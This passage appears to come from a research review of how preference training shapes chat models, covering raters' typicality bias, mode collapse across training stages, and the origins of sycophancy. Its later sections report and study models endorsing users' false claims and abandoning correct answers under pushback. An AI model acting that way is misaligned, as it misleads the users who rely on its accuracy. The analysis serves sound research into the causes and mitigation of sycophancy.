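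Finally, the outcome in the regression is helpfulness, so where predictable answers are also clearer, part of α is a fair reward for clarity.

### Controls that HelpSteer already contains

HelpSteer's raters also scored each answer for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could test some of these explanations without collecting new data. They could add the difference in each score to the regression, or keep only pairs that match on all three scores. Measuring an answer's length directly is better than relying on the verbosity score.

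Coherence is the most useful of these controls and the hardest to interpret. HelpSteer defines it as consistency and clarity of expression. Adjusting for it would remove the penalty for garbled answers, but also some of the effect of reading ease, because raters are likely to call an answer clear if they find it easy to read. If α stayed near 0.57 after the adjustment, the case for a typicality bias would be much stronger. If α fell to zero, the result would be ambiguous, since the coherence score could reflect both real merit and bias. Restricting the analysis to pairs in which both answers got the top coherence score would help show whether predictability matters among well-written answers.

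Complexity needs similar care because simple answers may be both more predictable and better suited to a beginner's question. HelpSteer has no separate relevance score, so researchers would have to collect one.

Nobody appears to have published these checks. For now, α measures how strongly an answer's predictability to a large base model is associated with its rated helpfulness, among answers that raters scored as equally correct. A typicality bias would produce a positive α, but so would several legitimate preferences, and the estimate does not separate their effects.

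### Predictable text is not always easy or familiar

Even if α stayed the same under better controls, that would not show that raters were responding to ease of reading. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 human-written articles with rewrites by a language model told to keep the information the same. The rewrites were more predictable in context but used longer and rarer words. To estimate reading effort, they trained another model on eye-tracking recordings of readers. It predicted that readers would spend more time on each word of the rewrites, but slightly less time overall because the rewrites were shorter. These reading times were predicted, not measured, but they show how text can be more predictable as a whole and still harder to read word by word.

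How predictable a text is to a base model also differs from how familiar its style is to someone used to chatbots. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their chat versions the same openings from human-written texts and compared the continuations at similar lengths. In all five types of writing they tested, including fiction, news and scientific abstracts, the chat versions' text shared fewer and shorter exact phrases with a large collection of human writing than the base models' text did. A rater who has read thousands of chatbot answers may find their style familiar even though it is less common in the text that base models learn from.

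### Do people prefer the words that chatbots overuse?

Research on overused words is a separate way to test what raters prefer. Chatbots write "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" far more often than people do, and one explanation is that raters preferred answers containing such words.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT overused. They had ChatGPT write two abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and asked participants in India which they preferred. In the 607 ratings that remained after exclusions, participants chose the abstracts without the words slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174).

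The result depended on whether one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. In the half of the pairs where it did, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which could easily have been chance. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. They also thought that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words had made some abstracts worse.

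Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided this problem in the second experiment of *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 abstracts and recorded which words the chat version used more. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The chat version then wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, with no instruction about which words to use. The researchers selected 30 pairs of these abstracts, similar in length, in which one abstract contained many of the overused words and the other few. They left out any abstract containing the best-known overused words, including "delve".

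The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding inattentive participants and hasty answers, they kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. If they had no preference, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test.

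That test treats every rating as independent, but each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report a highly significant result (z = 33.2), but this tests whether the 52.4% differs from zero, not from 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%. The participants may have had a slight preference for the overused words, but the experiment doesn't establish that this preference would hold for other pairs of abstracts.

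The preference didn't grow with the number or strength of the cues either. The pairs containing "nuanced" had the largest differences in overused words, yet participants chose the abstract with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with more overused words 54.5% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test. It resembles the earlier reaction to "delve" and the laboratory finding that people give less weight to a cue once they notice it.

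These experiments do not replicate the HelpSteer result. The chat model uses the words in the second experiment much more than the base model does, so a preference for them is not a preference for text that is typical for the base model. Juzek and Ward's first study also found that ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones for a Llama 2 base model, but much more predictable for the chat version. If raters do like these words, it may be because the words sound scholarly. Juzek and Ward suggest that someone skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

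No direct replication of the rating experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) extends the word counts well beyond English, but word counts don't measure what raters prefer. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, though individual raters differed. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that 45% of participants preferred abstracts edited by a language model, compared with 27–28% each for abstracts written entirely by people or by a model. This preference came mainly from participants who knew how each abstract had been written, and there was no significant difference among those who did not know. Both preference studies changed many features of the text at once, so neither isolates the effect of familiar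 wording.

### An experiment that would isolate familiarity

Researchers could separate familiarity from quality by varying what raters have read beforehand, without having to find equally good answers. They would write two answers, A and B, that make the same points at the same length but use different unusual phrases or analogies. Half of the raters would first read other material containing A's phrases, and the other half would read material containing B's. All of them would then choose between A and B. If A were slightly better written, it would have the same advantage in both groups, so a reliable difference between the groups' choices would come from what they had read. Zajonc rotated his nonsense words among participants for the same reason.

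The laboratory findings on repetition imply that the phrases should be new to the raters and that they should read the earlier material without judging it.

If exposure led raters to choose A 46% of the time in one group and 54% in the other, the researchers would need about 1,200 independent ratings in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 47.6% and 52.4%, they would need about 3,400. They would need more ratings in either case if each person rated several pairs.

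This design tests familiarity but not predictability or ease. To test those, the researchers could reword an answer to make it more or less predictable to a base model, have independent readers confirm that its content and quality are unchanged, and time raters as they read each version. If raters preferred the predictable version only when it was also quicker to read, ease would be the likely reason. If they preferred it even when both versions took equally long, the preference would need another explanation.

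## From a preference for typical text to less varied output

Chat models give much less varied answers than the base models they come from. When Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model for a joke about coffee five times, it gave the same pun about getting mugged each time. Asked to name a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time. Newer models have the problem too. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

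Zhang and colleagues argue that raters' preference for typical text is a fundamental cause of this mode collapse. They show mathematically that such a preference would narrow a model's answers. How much of the narrowing the preference explains depends on its strength and on other causes that can have the same effect.

### How the bias sharpens a distribution

The argument starts from the earlier formula for the score that raters' choices imply:

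r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π₀(y)

It also uses the optimum of preference training:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting the score into the optimum gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · ln π₀(y)) / Z

The last exponential equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the π₀(y) at the front:

π*(y) = π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/β

Without a typicality bias, α is zero and γ is 1, so two equally good answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so an answer that was twice as likely as another equally good answer becomes 2^γ times as likely.

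Typicality therefore matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, which have many answers of similar quality. A large enough difference in real quality can outweigh raters' preference for typical text.

The derivation uses π₀ both to measure typicality and as the reference model. In practice, a base model measures typicality, and the reference model is usually the SFT model. If the two differ, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probability by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The result still favours typical text but is no longer an exact power of either distribution.

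### Four equally good jokes

Suppose the reference model chooses among four equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Putting the HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, directly into the formula with β = 0.1 gives γ = 6.7. The most typical joke's probability then rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the two least typical jokes almost disappear.

But 0.57 is the weight on the average log-likelihood per token, and the formula uses the weight on the whole answer's log-likelihood. For a 20-token joke, that weight is 0.57/20, so the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(20 × 0.1) = 1.285.

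| Calculation | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| α applied to the whole answer, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 87% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| α applied per token, β = 0.1 | 1.285 | 44% | 30% | 18% | 7% |
| α applied per token, β = 0.01 | 3.85 | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0% |

These shares come from an illustrative calculation, not from measurements of any model. With the units corrected, the bias barely changes the mix at β = 0.1 and produces something like mode collapse only with much stronger optimization, at β = 0.01. For 200-token answers, the exponents are closer to 1, at about 1.03 for β = 0.1 and 1.29 for β = 0.01.

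However, these four jokes hardly differ in typicality. Joke A is four times as likely as joke D, but over 20 tokens that is a difference of only 0.07 natural-log units per token. Among HelpSteer's matched pairs, one standard deviation is about 0.6 units. The bias has a much larger effect on answers that differ by that amount.

Suppose the reference model writes conventional jokes half the time and strange ones the other half, and the conventional jokes are 0.6 units per token more predictable. Each strange joke is very unlikely, but there are many more of them. With β = 0.1, the bias multiplies the odds of a conventional joke by exp(0.57 × 0.6/0.1), or about 31, whatever the jokes' length. Conventional jokes then make up 97% of the output. If the two kinds differed by only 0.1 units per token, conventional jokes would make up 64%.

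The same α can therefore leave the choice among similar jokes almost unchanged while nearly eliminating a whole style of joke. To predict how much a particular model's output will narrow, researchers also need to know β and how widely the model's equally good answers vary in predictability per token. The estimate of α may be too high, because it may include raters' legitimate preferences for coherence or relevance.

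### Variety lost at each training stage

If raters' choices cause the narrowing, most of it should appear when developers train on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues checked this with Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each training stage. They had each version write many poems from the same prompt and measured how much the poems differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the model after DPO 10.8%. SFT, which uses no preference pairs, removed more than half of the original variety, and DPO then removed about half of what remained.

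Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a broader comparison using models from Olmo 3, an open family with 7 billion parameters per model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, coding, mathematics and fiction. The Think models learned from reasoning written by two other language models, while the Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

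| Models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at final reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | −54% | −22% | – | 24% (after DPO) |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, 15 tasks | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

All changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. The Tulu and Olmo figures come from different tasks, so only their general patterns can be compared.

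The Think models lost most of their variety at SFT and very little at DPO, while the Instruct models lost much more at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the data's effect, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model. That model had already lost variety, and Instruct's SFT restored some of it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study of other models in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, the answers to a given question all meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test.

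Instruct's preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged, so even a large drop in variety at DPO may partly reflect that model's preferences and is not necessarily evidence about human raters.

### Why imitation narrows a model

SFT trains a model to imitate examples, and the examples may be less varied than the base model's own output. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name. The stories were more varied for larger base models, but generally less varied for larger models among their released chat versions.

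Those chat versions had also been through preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. But Springer and colleagues also trained models with SFT alone, and found that a model's stories became less varied the more closely it fitted the examples and the more examples it was trained on.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that SFT can also increase variety. They measured how often two answers to the same question match. Before SFT, three of their four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did in large opinion surveys. After training on enough real survey responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' solutions were more varied than people's before SFT and became less varied, moving closer to the human level.

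The two results are consistent if SFT brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its training examples. Reasoning from two language models is a less varied source than thousands of survey respondents.

Raters' preferences could still contribute indirectly. Some of Instruct's SFT examples came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. If those preferences favoured typical text, a model that imitated GPT-4 could learn to produce typical text before its own preference training. Measuring diversity after each stage cannot show whether this happened.

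Some of the lost variety was also worthless, because base models produce many different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, so most of the narrowing there was real. Only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

Fiction has no correct answers, so they compared the variety of the stories with a model judge's preferences. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while those from Think and Instruct were only as varied as about 2.6. The judge preferred Think and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, but the judge preferred its stories in only about half of its comparisons. Training can therefore improve individual stories while making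 them more alike, although the judge may favour conventional stories.

### How optimization can narrow answers without a typicality bias

Preference training can also reduce variety when raters don't care about typicality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person with no strong preference between two synonyms. RLHF can still produce a model that uses one of them almost every time, because strong optimization magnifies small majorities.

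Suppose 51% of raters choose one of two synonyms and the reference model uses both equally often. At β = 0.1, the trained model uses the favoured word 60% of the time, and at β = 0.01, 98% of the time. A 51% to 49% split could come from chance in the labels, and it could favour the less typical word.

The KL penalty can introduce a different distortion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that the penalty carries the reference model's biases into the trained model, even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. One of the paper's examples is a request to suggest a drink, with coffee and tea as possible answers. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer tea. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained model's odds for coffee are the reference odds multiplied by the raters'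 odds, or 4/1 × 2/3 = 8/3. The trained model therefore suggests coffee 73% of the time, even though most raters prefer tea.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model almost always gives one answer and the raters' opinion hardly matters. They found this to be common in random pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The reference model usually gave nearly all the pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be far less probable.

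The KL penalty explains why a model may fail to reflect what a minority, or even a majority, of raters want, but it is a weaker explanation for why the model's output becomes less varied than the reference model's. If raters are evenly split between coffee and tea, the trained model keeps the reference model's 80–20 split, whatever the value of β. The output can become less varied only if raters prefer one drink to the other.

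Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the penalty with a reward for varied output, so that a 60–40 split among raters would produce a 60–40 split in the model's answers. Models trained with the basic version sometimes produced gibberish, including long repetitions of the word "thank". In two experiments, a modified version brought the models' choices 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences on their measure. This approach would limit the effect of a typicality bias but not remove it, because if raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the model learns to do the same.

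*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward alone is enough to cause collapse. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model learns more from answers it produces more often. Suppose two answers earn the same above-average reward, but the model gives one 40% of the time and the other 10%. Training initially raises the first answer's score four times as fast, so its lead grows. The paper's remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its probability.

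The Olmo results suggest that this narrowing is possible but not inevitable. RL-Zero kept 93% of its base model's diversity after reinforcement learning. However, on a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's final reinforcement learning stage reduced its diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The reward in that stage came from an automatic check, so raters' taste could not have caused the loss.

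### Whether the surviving answers are typical

A typicality bias should leave a model with the answers that were already most likely under its base model. Some collapsed answers fit this prediction. According to Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 59% of the stories in one dataset written by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time", a very conventional opening.

Others fit it poorly. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and all three of their examples continued with "Elara vanished". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists character names among the expressions that language models use orders of magnitude more often than people do. The chat model in Juzek and Ward's experiment used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as its base model.

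Sharpening can make a rare word common, but only if answers containing it were already likely for the prompt. "Elara" might meet this condition, because every name is fairly rare and one has to be the most likely. "Nuanced" seems less likely to meet it, because the base model hardly ever used the word when continuing the same abstracts. A preference for words that sound scholarly would explain the increased use of "nuanced" better than a preference for typical text.

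The fiction in the Olmo study is also hard to explain by sharpening alone. As the Think models' stories became more alike in meaning, their wording became more varied, whereas sharpening should normally make wording more repetitive too. Their score for phrase variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in phrase variety may reflect repetitive text from the base model, which the researchers sampled at a lower temperature than its developers recommend.

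Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, allows another rough test. Raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, so if sharpening were the only problem, developers could restore variety among equally good answers by raising the temperature. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that this works badly. Across 14 models, good next tokens were mixed with bad ones far down the list of possibilities, so a higher temperature let in nonsense before it recovered much useful variety. The test is rough because temperature acts on one token at a time, while the formula applies to whole answers.

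### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to recover variety without retraining the model. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a particular joke when the prompt requests one joke but a varied set when it requests a range of jokes.

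In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, with the same total number of answers. Larger models benefited more. The researchers also asked people to rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included a plain request for a list as a comparison:

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | Verbalized Sampling |
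|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities as well seemed to help more.

A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compared the two methods on GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found no clear advantage in asking for probabilities over asking for a plain list. Its measure adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible score. On 92 open-ended questions with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with a plain list and 8.7% when the request also asked for probabilities. The Llama model scored 10.0% and 9.2%. With Zhang and colleagues' original wording, asking for probabilities made almost no difference, and both models scored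 lower than with the plain list.

This was not an exact replication. Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as the model could think of, while Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five at a time because quality falls when a model writes too many. The two studies also measured diversity differently. Asking for several answers clearly increases variety, but the benefit of adding probabilities is uncertain and may depend on the task.

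Asking for lists also lowered answer quality. Liu and colleagues found that, for a randomly chosen model, asking for one answer at a time gave about 14 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for a full list gave about 28 distinct answers, but average quality fell to 3.7, and answers tended to get worse further down the list.

### Why a successful prompt does not identify the cause

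The explanation for Verbalized Sampling starts from a model that has already collapsed, and it applies whatever caused the collapse. A model writing its fifth joke can also see the first four and avoid repeating them. This would help a model that had narrowed because of its SFT examples, a small β or an automatic reward.

The Tulu results support this point. Poems written with Verbalized Sampling had a diversity score of about 30% after every training stage. Poems requested directly scored only 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the model had seen any preference pairs. Verbalized Sampling was therefore already correcting a loss of diversity that Tulu's own preference data could not have caused.

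The method does show that much of the base model's variety survives training. On poems, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that diversity collapse can't be addressed only by changes made after training, but their experiment tested only whether switching off the models' written reasoning would restore variety. Their conclusion is too strong if it means no prompt can help. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories together helped, but did not close the gap with the base models.

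Zhang and colleagues measured the bias and tested a prompt, but did not retrain a model on preference data with the bias removed. A direct test would train two copies of the same SFT model with the same β. One would learn from ordinary preference pairs, and the other from the same number of pairs, chosen so that the more typical of two equally good answers won only half the time. If the second copy's answers were as good as the first's but more varied, the difference in variety would show how much of the collapse came from rewarding typicality.

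## Agreement with the user and the growth of sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it is wrong or unsound. A sycophantic model might praise a weak argument because the user wrote it, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Sycophancy has several possible causes, and one is that raters may reward it.

### Agreement in human preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants tested. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. Developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers.

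For each pair, GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, writing quality and friendliness. Two of the features were agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with their implied beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so matching the user's beliefs could raise it from 50% to about 56% at most. Belief matching was still consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor than belief matching in some versions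 of the analysis.

But users are often right, and a model should agree with them when they are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model assign users' claims labels such as valid, invalid or contested, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this method to three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people who compare two models' answers on a public website; and Community Alignment, which contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries.

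| Dataset | Answers equally agreeable | Raters preferred the more agreeable answer, when they differed | Raters preferred the wrongly agreeing answer, when only one wrongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 59% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52% | 59% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 70% | 52% | 50% |

The last two columns are calculated from the rates in the paper. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters leaned toward agreement even when it was unwarranted, but in Community Alignment they were almost evenly split. Raters also disliked unwarranted disagreement. An answer that wrongly challenged a valid claim beat one that didn't only 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the dataset. So raters preferred agreement partly because they preferred correct answers.

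The differences between datasets are larger for particular kinds of claim. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but was slightly lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment. These figures are rough because the three grading models often gave different judgments of which answer was more agreeable, though the overall direction in every dataset was the same with all three.

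A reward model could learn to reward sycophancy even from accurate labels. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will mostly be right to prefer responses that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is valid.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with false claims. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let p be the share of agreeing answers from the reference model. As before, the optimum of preference training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and divides it by Z. Write m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ for its average over the correcting answers. The change in the rate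 of agreement is then

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient.)

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets one reward and every correcting answer gets another. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its reward is 0.405 higher, as with the two bear stories. Suppose the reference model agrees 10% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 9. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.405/β). With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the model agrees about 14% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, and the model agrees about 86.5% of the time, even though raters chose the correction 40% of the time.

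The same reward can affect models differently because of the factor p(1 − p). If a reference model almost never endorses a particular false claim, training has little to amplify.

Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. When optimization is weak, only the average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When optimization is strong, a few very high scores can determine whether agreement rises. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 5%, perhaps the most eloquent, score 1, so agreeing answers score lower on average. Under weak optimization (β = 1), the rate of agreement falls from 10% to about 9%, but under strong optimization (β = 0.1), it rises to about 99%. A developer who tested only weak optimization could conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

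### Tracing the reward to raters' choices

Raters create the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers when they compare one kind with the other. Comparing two agreeing answers shows which is better, but not whether agreement should earn more reward than correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define raters' bias as the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs with one answer of each kind. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, this bias equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds. If the fit is imperfect, a large enough bias still produces a reward gap in the same direction.

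Training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers win most of the votes. Suppose they get 60% of the votes against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% against the tenth, which is unusually convincing. They win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09 because the heavy loss to the tenth correction outweighs the narrow wins. Since this average is negative, weak optimization would reduce agreement.

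This bias favors whatever the user believes, whichever side of a debate that is. Balancing a dataset between left-wing and right-wing users would not remove it, because raters could still prefer responses that agree with the user in both groups.

The shares in the preference datasets give a rough idea of the possible effect. If all mixed pairs are treated alike and the model again starts out agreeing 10% of the time, then with β = 0.1 the share in HH-RLHF would raise unwarranted agreement to about 73%. The share in Chatbot Arena would raise it to about 49%, and the share in Community Alignment to only about 11%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, since the wrongly agreeing answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

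### What reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

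They then tested whether this tilt predicted how a model would behave under optimization. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the remaining prompts. The researchers had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so the tilt was not simply a property of the answers being selected.

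Stronger optimization can thus make some forms of sycophancy worse while reducing the rest. This fits the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, who optimized against the reward model for Claude 2. In one test, the model repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem less often under best-of-N selection but more often during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

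The 30% to 40% figure describes reward models, not raters. It does not show how much of the tilt came from human labels.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, the one trained with the right penalty stays closest to the ordinary trained model. For a single prompt, the right penalty is

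λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with constant rewards, λ is 0.405 whatever the value of β. It cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and restores the rate of agreement to 10%. In the example with a few eloquent answers, agreement needs no penalty at β = 1 but a penalty of about 0.70 at β = 0.1.

The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the reference model already had. Calculating it for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the paper suggests one penalty for all prompts with false claims. Because the reward gap differs from prompt to prompt, a shared penalty will be too large for some and too small for others.

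Detecting agreement is the harder problem. The developer needs to know that the user's claim is false and whether the answer endorses it, and a model under strong optimization may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

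### Sycophancy from labels that do not reward it

Preference training can increase sycophancy without bias from raters. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 Instruct factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

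The preference data did not seem to teach sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which a model gave in to a mistaken objection. A model judge labeled 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time.

The source of the answers mattered more. For about half of the pairs, Olmo's developers took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a small one. When challenged, the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. DPO apparently taught the trained model to resemble the large Qwen model in general, including its tendency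 to give in when challenged, although none of the answers displayed that tendency.

This is consistent with the formula for amplification, which describes what happens on one prompt once its rewards are known, because a trained model also carries what it learns on some prompts over to others. A rise in sycophancy after preference training is therefore weak evidence about raters unless researchers also examine the labels and where the answers came from. Blank and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so the size of this effect in larger models is unknown.

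### Is a preference for agreement a familiarity effect?

Where raters do favour agreement, ease of processing may be one reason. An answer that fits a rater's own beliefs should be easier to process, which would make it more pleasant to read and, through the truth effect, more believable. But a rater who thinks the user is wrong should find a correction easier to process. Repeating the user's claim from the prompt should give the agreeing answer little advantage, because a correction usually repeats the claim too in order to deny it.

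Shapira and colleagues suggest two other explanations that do not involve ease. One is self-agreement, in which raters favour answers that match their own opinions because they think those opinions are correct. The other is warmth, in which raters reward an answer for supporting the user or sparing them embarrassment, even if the raters don't share the user's belief.

The explanations make different predictions:

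| Explanation | If the rater thinks the user is wrong | If the user states no view | If the agreeing answer is made harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Prefers the correction | Prefers the answer that fits the rater's beliefs | Preference for it weakens |
| Self-agreement | Prefers the correction | Prefers the answer that fits the rater's beliefs | Little change |
| Warmth | May still prefer agreement | No preference | Little change |

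It is hard to tell whether raters prefer a response because it is easy to read or because it agrees with them, since both qualities depend on the rater's beliefs. Varying only the ease of reading would separate the two effects, but no study of sycophancy seems to have done this.

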